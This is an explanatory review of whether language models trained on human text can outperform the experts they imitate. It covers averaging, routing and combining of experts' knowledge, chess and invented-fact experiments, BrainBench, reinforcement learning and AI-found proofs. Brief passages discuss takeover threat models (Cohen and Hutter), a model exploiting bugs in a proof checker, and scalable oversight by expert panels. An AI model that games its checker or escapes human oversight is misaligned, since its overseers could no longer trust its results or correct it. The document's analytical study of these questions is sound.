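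Suppose a share p of writers finish a sentence one way, and the rest finish it another way. If the model gives the first ending a probability x, its average penalty is:

−p ln(x) − (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

This is lowest when x equals p. If 70% of the texts that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 30% say Sydney, the model does best by giving Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%. Its probabilities therefore work like a poll of the people who wrote about the subject, weighted by how much each person wrote.

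### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham lists five ways in which a model that imitates people could beat them:

- *Noise:* People give different answers to the same question, and one person may answer differently on different days. A model that always gives the typical answer avoids this variation.
- *Specialisation:* People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical text about water will sound like a hydrologist.
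- *Interpolation:* A model can combine what several people wrote and answer a question that none of them could.
- *Priors:* These are a learner's assumptions before it sees any evidence. If a model's assumptions fit the world better than people's do, it may find patterns in their records that they missed.
- *Tacit knowledge:* People can often recognise a persuasive advertisement without being able to write one. A model that predicts their reactions accurately has captured that knowledge, and a program can use it to search for the most persuasive wording.

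The first three are averaging, routing and combining. The last two aren't forms of pooling, because they could help a model beat a single person who supplied all its data.

A farming example, based on Cunningham's algebra, shows how interpolation works. Two farmers both know that a field with fertiliser and irrigation yields 10 tonnes. One has also seen a field with only irrigation, which yielded 7 tonnes, and the other has seen one with only fertiliser, which yielded 6. Neither has seen a field with no fertiliser and no irrigation. If the two effects add up, such a field yields 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 tonnes. A model that learned from both farmers could work this out, but neither farmer could do it alone. The estimate would be wrong if the effects didn't add up. For example, if fertiliser does nothing on dry land, the true yield is 6 tonnes.

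In 2023, Cunningham found little evidence for the last three mechanisms and knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people through better priors. Many tests can't reveal such a case, because they use people's answers as the answer key. If the people are wrong and the model is right, the test counts the model as wrong.

### Why a perfect copy can't beat the best expert

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a formal theory. It defines transcendence as a model scoring higher than every one of the experts whose output it was trained on, which meets the strong standard.

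Their first result is that exact copying never achieves this if every expert is equally likely to answer every question. With k experts, a perfect copy gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. A person's expected score is the sum of each answer's probability times its value, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

copy's score = (expert 1's score + … + expert k's score) / k

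An average can't be higher than the largest number in it. If three chess players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, a model that copies all three equally finds it 40% of the time. More training data wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

Each answer from the copy is equivalent to picking one expert at random and repeating what that person would say. The experts' errors therefore don't cancel, as they do when guesses about an ox's weight are averaged.

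### Why choosing the likeliest answer works like a vote

Users can change how a language model picks from its probabilities by adjusting a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer in proportion to its probability. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answers, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely one. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

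Suppose all the players in a training set choose the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among three blunders, so each blunder gets 20%. A perfect copy also plays the best move 40% of the time. At lower temperatures it does better:

| Temperature | Best move | Each blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

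At a temperature near zero, the model plays the move that would win a vote among a huge crowd of these players. The best move wins even though most players choose wrong, because their votes are split among three other moves. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature makes the model outperform every expert it learned from exactly when its most likely answers score higher than the best expert's.

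The vote fails when too many players make the same mistake. Suppose that in half of all positions, 70% of players find the best move, while in the other half only 10% find it and 60% choose the same wrong move. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time overall. A model that always plays the most likely move will be right in the first half of the positions and wrong in the second, so it will find the best move 50% of the time. If most players choose the same wrong move in every position, the model will never find the best one.

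A single expert can be enough if that person's mistakes are random. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits after deliberately making some of the labels wrong. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when every label was correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and only 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even in the last case, the correct label was still the most common one for each digit, at 20% of the labels compared with about 9% for each of the nine others.

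Each image in that experiment had only one label, so the network couldn't find the majority label for an image. It had to learn from similar images. A language model must do the same, since most questions people ask it don't appear word for word in its training text.

### Chess players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess website that gives players a rating based on their results. They trained three small language models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models saw only the written moves and the result, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

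Near zero temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the standard formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model beat the players it was trained on, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass that rating at any temperature.

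Most of the improvement came from a few important positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move made by the model trained on the weakest players. Choosing the likeliest move instead of copying the players raised this chance by an average of about two percentage points, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places, so choosing the most common move avoids many of these blunders.

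Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its players were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players make fewer careless blunders that a vote could remove, and their remaining mistakes may come from ideas that nobody at their level understands.

The games fit this explanation but don't prove it. In positions that came up often, moves varied least among players rated up to 1500, more among those rated up to 1300, and most among those rated up to 1000. But moves also vary little when players all find the best one, so low variety doesn't show that players shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't measure variety in most middle-game positions, because these occurred only once. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may be unable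 to get much beyond 1500, whoever it learns from. Training a larger model on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

### When experts write about what they know

The proof that copying can't beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. But lawyers write most of the text about law, and cryptographers most of the text about cryptography. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and describes three kinds of transcendence: skill denoising (averaging), skill selection (routing) and skill generalization (combining).

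Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. The score of a model that copies their writing depends on how much of the text about each field comes from its specialist:

| Specialist's share of the text in each field | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 58% |
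| 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

The model beats both people whenever specialists write more than half of the text about their own fields. It can do this at a temperature of 1 and without being given the specialists' identities. A legal question resembles text that mostly came from the lawyer, so the model tends to answer as the lawyer would.

Abreu and colleagues proved a general condition for two experts, A and B. For a copy to beat both, this product must be positive when averaged over the test questions:

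(A's accuracy − B's accuracy) × (A's share of the text − B's share of the text)

For the copy to outperform every expert, whoever is more accurate on a question must tend to write more about it, but that alone is not enough. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time in both fields and wrote 80% of all the text, this condition would hold, but the copy would score only 86%, less than the lawyer.

A low temperature can also help when everyone writes equally about every field. Suppose three specialists answer four-option questions, always correctly in their own field and by guessing in the other two. On any question, the right answer gets an average probability of (100% + 25% + 25%) / 3 = 50%, while each wrong answer gets about 17%. Choosing the most likely answer is then always right, although each specialist is right only half the time across the three fields. But real non-specialists often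 share a misconception instead of guessing, and then it matters much more who writes about each field.

On some subjects, the least knowledgeable people write the most. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories and astrology as examples. When asked about the characteristics of Virgos in 2023, GPT-4 listed their supposed traits as facts, much as an astrologer would.

A model could reduce this problem by learning which sources to rely on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) argues that ordinary training may teach it to do so. However, *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy for language models, points out that training text usually isn't labeled with its source. Models must therefore distinguish sources mainly by style, so they could give too much weight to an error written in the style of a textbook.

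### A test with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested each kind of transcendence by creating an imaginary world with about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the real names with invented ones so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained a language model on those paragraphs.

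In the denoising test, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had a false belief in place of each of the others, such as the wrong city for someone's place of death. Trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as one expert.

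On a typical fact, 20 of the 100 experts give the true answer, while the other 80 are spread over many false ones. If there are 100 possible false answers, each gets less than one vote on average. This case is very favourable because the experts' errors are independent by design.

For the selection test, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert different strengths. Experts knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts. The researchers also varied how closely experts stuck to topics they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert who was right about 30% of a topic had a 30% chance of writing down each fact about it, and never mentioned a topic they knew nothing about. At the loosest, experts wrote down a fifth of the facts even on topics where all their beliefs were false.

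With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Its accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to what they knew. The test didn't cover experts who wrote about everything equally, or who wrote most about the subjects they understood least.

### Questions that no expert could answer

The generalization test resembles a hidden profile because each answer requires facts that different experts hold. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film's screenplay and another knows which award that screenwriter received. Neither expert alone can name the award that the film's screenwriter received, but a model that learned from both has both of the facts required to answer.

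For this test, Abreu and colleagues used a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They taught it the single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that one expert could work out alone. Then they asked it two-step questions that needed facts from two experts.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right kind | 20% |
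| Model that must answer at once | 34% |
| Same, after training on more varied wording | 37% |
| Model that first writes down the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model knew nearly all the single facts, so its failures usually came from combining them. Writing down the screenwriter's name helped because it split one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that the model then has to select the right expert for each question instead of generalizing beyond what any one expert knows.

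They suggest that models learn to combine facts when doing so is simpler than memorising every combination. Memorising the two-step training examples would take 80,000 entries, while storing the single facts would take about 54,500, plus one rule for combining them. A learner that always preferred the simpler method should therefore have learned the rule, unless the rule was very hard to learn. The model's accuracy rose steadily as it saw more two-step examples, but 34% is far from full accuracy.

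Later experiments with small models found even less generalization. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and tested them on two-step questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. The models got about 97% of single facts right, so a model that combined them perfectly would have answered about 94% of two-step questions correctly (0.97²). The models answered only 1% to 2% correctly when the training text had never combined facts about the people in question, but up to 78% of new two-step questions when it had. They had apparently learned something specific to those people rather than a general method for combining facts.

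This may explain why Abreu and colleagues had more success. Many of the facts in their test questions had probably appeared in other two-step examples during training.

A model may answer poorly even when the prompt contains all the facts it needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Each prompt listed the birth years of three people and which other people were born in the same years. The models had to give the birth year of one of those others. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

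Tests with invented facts may underestimate what models can do with real ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that, without writing out their reasoning, models including GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Models may store facts that appeared in many contexts during original training in a more usable form than facts researchers add later.

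Larger and newer models do much better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning:

| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
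| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The two newer models did better when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, perhaps because this gave them more room for computation. The table shows those scores. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround that may have let some hidden reasoning through. None of the models did much better than chance on four-step questions.

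These results show that a model can combine facts it learned separately, but not that it can outperform the people who wrote those facts down, because one well-read person could know both Tesla's age and the periodic table. Most current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which avoids much of the difficulty.

### Tests with real experts

Researchers choose the mistakes that invented experts make, so real experts are a harder test. Psychologists have tried a simple version of this test since the 1950s. They fit an equation that predicts an expert's judgments from the information the expert saw, such as a patient's test results, and then use the equation in the expert's place. The equation approximates the expert's judgments but always gives the same judgment for the same information.

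*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) collects studies of this method, covering 39 tasks from medicine, business, education and psychology in which judges predicted outcomes such as bankruptcies or students' grades. In 28 tasks, the equation was more accurate than the judges it imitated. It was less accurate in 10 and equally accurate in one. In the median task, the correlation between prediction and outcome was only 0.04 higher for the equation than for the judges. This suggests that real judges make random errors that imitation can remove, but that much of their error is consistent, so the equation copies it.

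Guan and colleagues trained neural networks on eye scans that 31 doctors had graded for damage caused by diabetes. Two doctors gave the same scan the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw a scan again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. One network learned to predict the doctors' average opinion. Another learned to predict each doctor's grade separately and then combined the predictions, giving more weight to the more useful doctors. The second network agreed with a committee of three retinal specialists more often than the first did. Letting it weight the doctors differently for each scan brought no further improvement. The study compared networks with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them beat the best doctor.

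The closest test for language models is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). It is built from 200 recent summaries of neuroscience papers. Each question shows the real summary beside a version with a different result, and the task is to pick the real one. The researchers counted a language model's choice as the version whose text it assigned the higher probability.

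| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| 171 neuroscience experts | 63.4% |
| Experts in the top fifth for knowledge of the question's topic, by their own rating | 66.2% |
| Language models, on average | 81.4% |

Models trained only to predict text did better than versions trained further for conversation, so imitation alone was enough to beat the average expert. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, so they must have used the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the papers.

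On BrainBench, models beat the average expert, but transcendence means beating the best one. The experts' ratings of their own knowledge are a weak way to identify matched specialists. Luo and colleagues also did not compare the models with a pool of experts. If people who are right 63.4% of the time erred independently, a majority vote of nine would be right 80% of the time and a vote of eleven 82%, about the same as the models. Real experts' errors overlap, so matching the models would take more people, if a vote could do it at all.

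The models probably also benefited from learning about more experimental results than any neuroscientist could. Scientific papers report what happened in experiments, so a model trained on them learns from the results as well as from their authors' opinions, and it can read far more papers than a person can. BrainBench can't show how much of the models' lead came from this wider knowledge and how much came from averaging out unreliable findings.

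Different questions were difficult for the models and for the experts. The correlation in question difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. As with medical diagnosis, adding people to a pool of models could therefore help even if the people were less accurate than the models.

A later test was less favourable to the models. *SciPredict* (2026) asked people and leading models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, without letting the models search the web. The human experts did about as well as the average model, but were much better at recognising which results they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on questions they rated most predictable and 5% of the time on those they thought impossible to predict, while the models' ratings of their own chances were unreliable. On BrainBench, by contrast,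 the models were more often right when they assigned one version a much higher probability than the other. The two tests measure confidence differently, so a model's probabilities may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

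## Where imitation of experts stops and what goes beyond it

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a model trained only by imitation can't do better than the people it copies. In its strong form, the claim is that the model can't beat the best individual expert. In its weaker form, the claim is that the model may beat every individual expert but can't exceed what they jointly know.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) argues that without a reward or some other correcting signal, a learner has "no mechanism to improve beyond the expert's limitations". This is true when the learner imitates a single expert who makes the same mistakes every time, but not when it imitates many experts whose mistakes differ. For example, a model trained on games by chess players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500.

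The weaker form is harder to test because "what the experts jointly know" is ambiguous. It could mean whatever they would work out if they shared their facts and reasoned together, or it could mean everything that follows from what they have written down, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The second meaning would set a far higher limit. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody knows most of those moves.

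A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, supports only the higher ceiling. If a model learns about the world only through experts' text, then:

information the model holds about the world ≤ information the text holds about the world

So if no recorded fact bears on whether a new drug damages the liver, more training on the same text can't settle the question, and someone has to test the drug. But a theorem follows from axioms already in the textbooks, so proving it takes reasoning and no new facts. The inequality therefore doesn't prevent a model from going well beyond what the experts have worked out.

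### When human answers are the answer key

Sometimes the ceiling is in the test. Suppose a doctor labels scans as healthy or diseased and is right 90% of the time. Researchers then score a model by how often it agrees with the doctor. If the model is right with probability m and its errors are independent of the doctor's, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

score = 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)

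| Model | True accuracy | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the doctor | 90% | 100% |
| Better than the doctor | 95% | 86% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |

The least accurate of the three models gets the highest score. Nobody could learn from this test that a model had better judgment than the doctor.

The experiment with handwritten digits shows how much such a test can understate accuracy. The network trained on labels that were wrong half the time was right about 98% of the time when scored against correct labels. It would have scored about 49% against labels as unreliable as the ones it learned from.

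Pooling the labels helps. If three such doctors err independently, a perfect model would score 97.2% against their majority label. But mistakes that the doctors share stay in the answer key, no matter how many doctors vote.

Mathematicians and computer scientists recently turned out to have widely shared a mistake. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps when n is large, and for decades nobody knew the exponent ω. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident ω was 2. In October and November 2026, OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4 for methods built from ordinary arithmetic. Anyone grading answers by those colleagues' opinions would have marked the correct one wrong.

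A biopsy, an election result or a proof removes this ceiling because it doesn't depend on the labellers' opinions. For other questions, such as which of two essays is better written, people's opinions may be the only standard available, so it is unclear what better judgment than theirs would mean.

### Arguments about what imitators can do

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that a large model must contain more knowledge than any one writer has. It has learned from more of Wikipedia and more programming languages than any person could, even if a specialist still knows a few of those languages better. Each answer may resemble the work of one person, but different prompts draw on different people's knowledge. Branwen thinks it is a remarkable universal claim to say that users could never draw on all of this knowledge together, even by retraining the model.

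One reply is that the model's knowledge may be scattered, so that some of it comes out only when the prompt sounds like a particular kind of writer, and no single prompt would reach all of it. The experiments with two-step questions partly support this, since models often had both facts but failed to combine them. But writing down the intermediate step recovered much of what was missing, which suggests that the knowledge is hard to reach but not inaccessible.

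In *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell sees language models as "a new means for organizing and coordinating human intelligence", not as rivals to individual minds. He draws on the chess experiment, where choosing the most likely move worked much like a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues themselves warned that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Farrell's description fits those chess models well, but it is less accurate for models that also learn from results no person supplied.

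Even a pure imitator might learn things that the people it imitates didn't know. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a model that learns to predict the positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write in his journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that found them would make better predictions, so training would favour it.

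The example is a good argument against the lower of the two joint ceilings, because people record much that they don't understand. It doesn't show whether a model would learn the laws in real training. A model might predict tomorrow's position quite well from rules of thumb, and If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

Another dispute, from an online forum, is about whether a model can imitate learning itself. Copying a chess program's current play is easy, but the sceptic doubted that a model could copy the process by which a program rated 2500 becomes one rated 3500. As a test, the sceptic proposed showing a model every stage of a program's progress from beginner to 2500, then asking it to continue to 3500 without playing any games or receiving further training. The sceptic expected it to fail, and thought that models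 would also fail to imitate a person who masters a new subject over several years.

Branwen answered that a language model could write out a list of board positions, look ahead from each one, correct its estimates and train on the corrections. The sceptic didn't dispute that this might work, but pointed out that the model would be learning from its own analysis. Another participant thought a good enough imitation of a person would learn as people do. Nobody in the debate ran the test, and the participants disagreed partly about how much can be added to imitation before it stops being imitation.

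If imitation did limit a model to human ability, that would be reassuring. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. They apply the same reasoning to a model that continues a story about an AI takeover. The model would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would work.

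Cohen and Hutter's argument is strongest for a model that faithfully imitates one person at a time. A model that always gives the likeliest answer, or combines facts from many authors, does something that none of the people it imitates would do. This weakens the step from "no human could" to "no imitator could", though it doesn't make a takeover likely. Cohen and Hutter also exclude models that choose actions to maximise a reward. AI companies now train their leading models first by imitation and then on rewards, so the argument covers only the first stage. The forum sceptic gave the example of a model that learns Pac-Man by copying people who are kind to the ghosts, and would soon stop being kind if it were then trained on its score.

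### Learning from results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. The score can come from the rules of a game, a test that a computer program must pass, or a proof checker. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand, as long as there is a reliable way to recognise a good one.

A common method compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its effect on training depends on:

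(attempt's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two successes. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 92% of groups. Imitation helps here because it can improve a weak model enough that some of its attempts succeed.

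A program can also learn from both imitation and its own results. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis built one that watches an expert, follows the expert while that seems to help, and relies on its own experience when it can do better. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard program that learned without an expert.

DeepMind's Go programs are the classic example of going beyond imitation. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started with a neural network trained to predict the moves of strong players on an online server. It predicted 57% of them correctly. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy won over 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people.

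AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. In each position it searched through possible continuations, and DeepMind trained its network to predict the move the search selected and the eventual winner of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network stronger moves to copy. AlphaGo Zero still learned partly by imitation, but it copied an improved version of itself, and the rules of Go determined who had won. It beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

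For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Later that year, AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's approach to reach superhuman strength in chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

These games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of them. Few experts do work that is so simple to score.

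### A robot that demonstrations stopped improving

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk to a bowl and pick it up. A scripted program demonstrated the task in about 150,000 simulated scenes.

| Training | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations | 40% |
| 50,000 demonstrations | 67% |
| 150,000 demonstrations | 67% |
| 150,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 83% |
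| 5,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 42% at best |

Tripling the scripted demonstrations from 50,000 to 150,000 brought no improvement, because the script used the bowl's exact position and the current stage of the task, which the robot didn't have. The robot had two cameras and a sense of its own posture but no memory of earlier moments, so it couldn't tell when to stop walking and start reaching. It often grasped too early and missed. With reinforcement learning, it received a score of 1 for picking up the bowl and 0 for anything else, and it learned to keep walking until the bowl was within reach.

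This ceiling is lower than the strong form of the imitation ceiling, because the robot levelled off below its scripted demonstrator. Reinforcement learning took the robot past that plateau, but Rayyan and colleagues don't report how often the script succeeds, so it's unclear whether the robot overtook it. A robot with some memory might also have learned more from the demonstrations. On a real robot, success rose from 17 of 30 trials to 22 of 30, a difference that could be chance. The gain in simulation, measured on 100 scenes, is more convincing.

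Reinforcement learning hardly helped the robot that had seen only 5,000 demonstrations. Rayyan and colleagues blame groups in which every attempt failed. But if the robot had a 40% chance of success in every scene, 98% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. Its successes must have been concentrated in the easier scenes, or something else limited its improvement. Another version, trained on 350,000 demonstrations with many kinds of objects, also started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62%. That version used twice as many groups for each update, so the comparison isn't exact, but the variety of demonstrations probably matters as well as the initial success rate.

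People can sometimes teach a robot a task that they can't do themselves. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three tasks at which skilled operators working by remote control succeeded at most once in ten tries. One was moving a plate of small tomatoes without spilling any. The operators could still easily say what had gone wrong. An AI coding agent worked out the likely failures and wrote rules that limited risky commands, then revised the rules after studying recorded attempts. With these rules, operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of tries. Robots trained on these attempts succeeded in 60% to 70% of tries with the rules still active. The robots were imitating a person and a program working together, which was much better than the person alone.

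### A proof that no expert had

Open problems in mathematics test the weaker form of the ceiling, because no expert has a solution to copy. One of the best known involves the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger n-by-n grids, the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes about n³ steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, which computer scientists write as VP ≠ VNP.

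On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains Anthropic's result. For an n × n grid, the number of additions and multiplications must be at least:

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)), for some positive constant c

The exponent of n on the right keeps growing with n, so the number of steps eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power of n. An AI result from earlier in 2026, which Aaronson describes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, had shown only that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as n² log log n, which is barely more than the n² steps needed to read the grid.

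An internal Claude model found Anthropic's claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

Much of the proof's material was already in the literature. Fortnow identifies a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen, an argument about the rank of matrices, and diagonalization, a very old method that constructs something different from every item on a list. The proof barely uses the algebraic geometry that a leading human research programme had relied on. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the two companies' proofs used similar techniques. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*,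 cites Tom Gur of Cambridge, who considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Fortnow and Gur can both be right if the models combined familiar tools in a new way.

Experts had shared their ideas about this problem for 47 years without solving it. The models therefore went beyond what the experts had worked out together, though no proof could go beyond what follows from the mathematics the experts had written down. Because companies usually train such models on results as well as text, the proof doesn't show how far imitation alone could have gone.

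A new proof also does not always show better judgment. Most specialists already expected VP ≠ VNP to be true. They had also guessed the answer to a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. In both cases AI proved what the experts had correctly expected. Matrix multiplication is better evidence of superhuman judgment because many experts were confident and wrong about it. In October 2026 an idea from an Anthropic model also helped two researchers refute half-century-old conjectures about how fast computers can solve two other basic problems.

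### Imitation, search and checking

Imitation gives a model its knowledge of the literature, and sometimes a complete plan. When Claude agents translated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, they followed it closely. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the work took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. The agents had to fill in a vast number of steps, but they knew where the argument was going, whereas for VP ≠ VNP there was no human proof to follow.

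Search, which means trying many possibilities, can add a great deal to what a model has learned. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of about 3,050 when it played without looking ahead and about 5,190 when it did. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI tried a general-purpose model on about 4,000 open mathematics problems and published 372 results in October. The solved problems took an average of about three hours' computing each, but more than 90% of the problems remained unsolved.

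With so many failures, a reliable checker is essential. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

1 − 0.99^k

If each attempt at a proof independently has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct proof is 63% with 100 attempts and over 99% with 500. The correct proof might appear only once, so a vote would be useless, but a checker can find it among hundreds of failures and let the system give it as the answer. A panel of human experts with the same checker would gain in the same way. Attempts by one model tend to share errors, so extra attempts help less than this calculation suggests.

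The record of AI proofs suggests that checking them is valuable. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. One of these, a claim of progress on the Hodge conjecture, contained a sign error. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which no person could check by reading. People can still check shorter arguments. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, but verified and simplified the argument themselves.

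A model that trains against a checker may also learn to exploit the checker's faults. Aaronson points out that past bugs in the proof checker Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He wants people to fix any bugs that remain, but sees no sign that the recent proofs depend on one.

Researchers could separate the effect of training on results from the effects of imitation and search by giving a model trained only on text the same problems, computing time and checker. If this model solved nearly as many problems, imitation and search would account for most of the success. If it solved few, the original model must have learned something from training on results that it hadn't learned from text.

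All three together have still not settled whether P equals NP, the more famous problem on which Valiant modelled his. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof within his lifetime and compares using language models on the problem to sending many cavemen to the moon. His forecast may be too cautious, as experts' forecasts about AI have recently been. But search can succeed only if some attempts have a realistic chance, and nobody knows whether any existing approach to P versus NP has one.

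Outside mathematics, programming and games, results are often slow or ambiguous. It may take years to learn whether a cancer treatment works, and a government that adopts one policy never sees what would have happened under another. In these fields, developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters are wrong about 10% of the questions, a model that copies their mistakes earns more reward than one that corrects them.

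## Using panels of specialists to oversee AI systems slightly better than any of them

Training on people's ratings passes the raters' mistakes on to the model, so developers need better raters. No single person knows enough to judge a system that outperforms every individual expert, but a panel of specialists might, if each member judges only the part of an answer in their own field.

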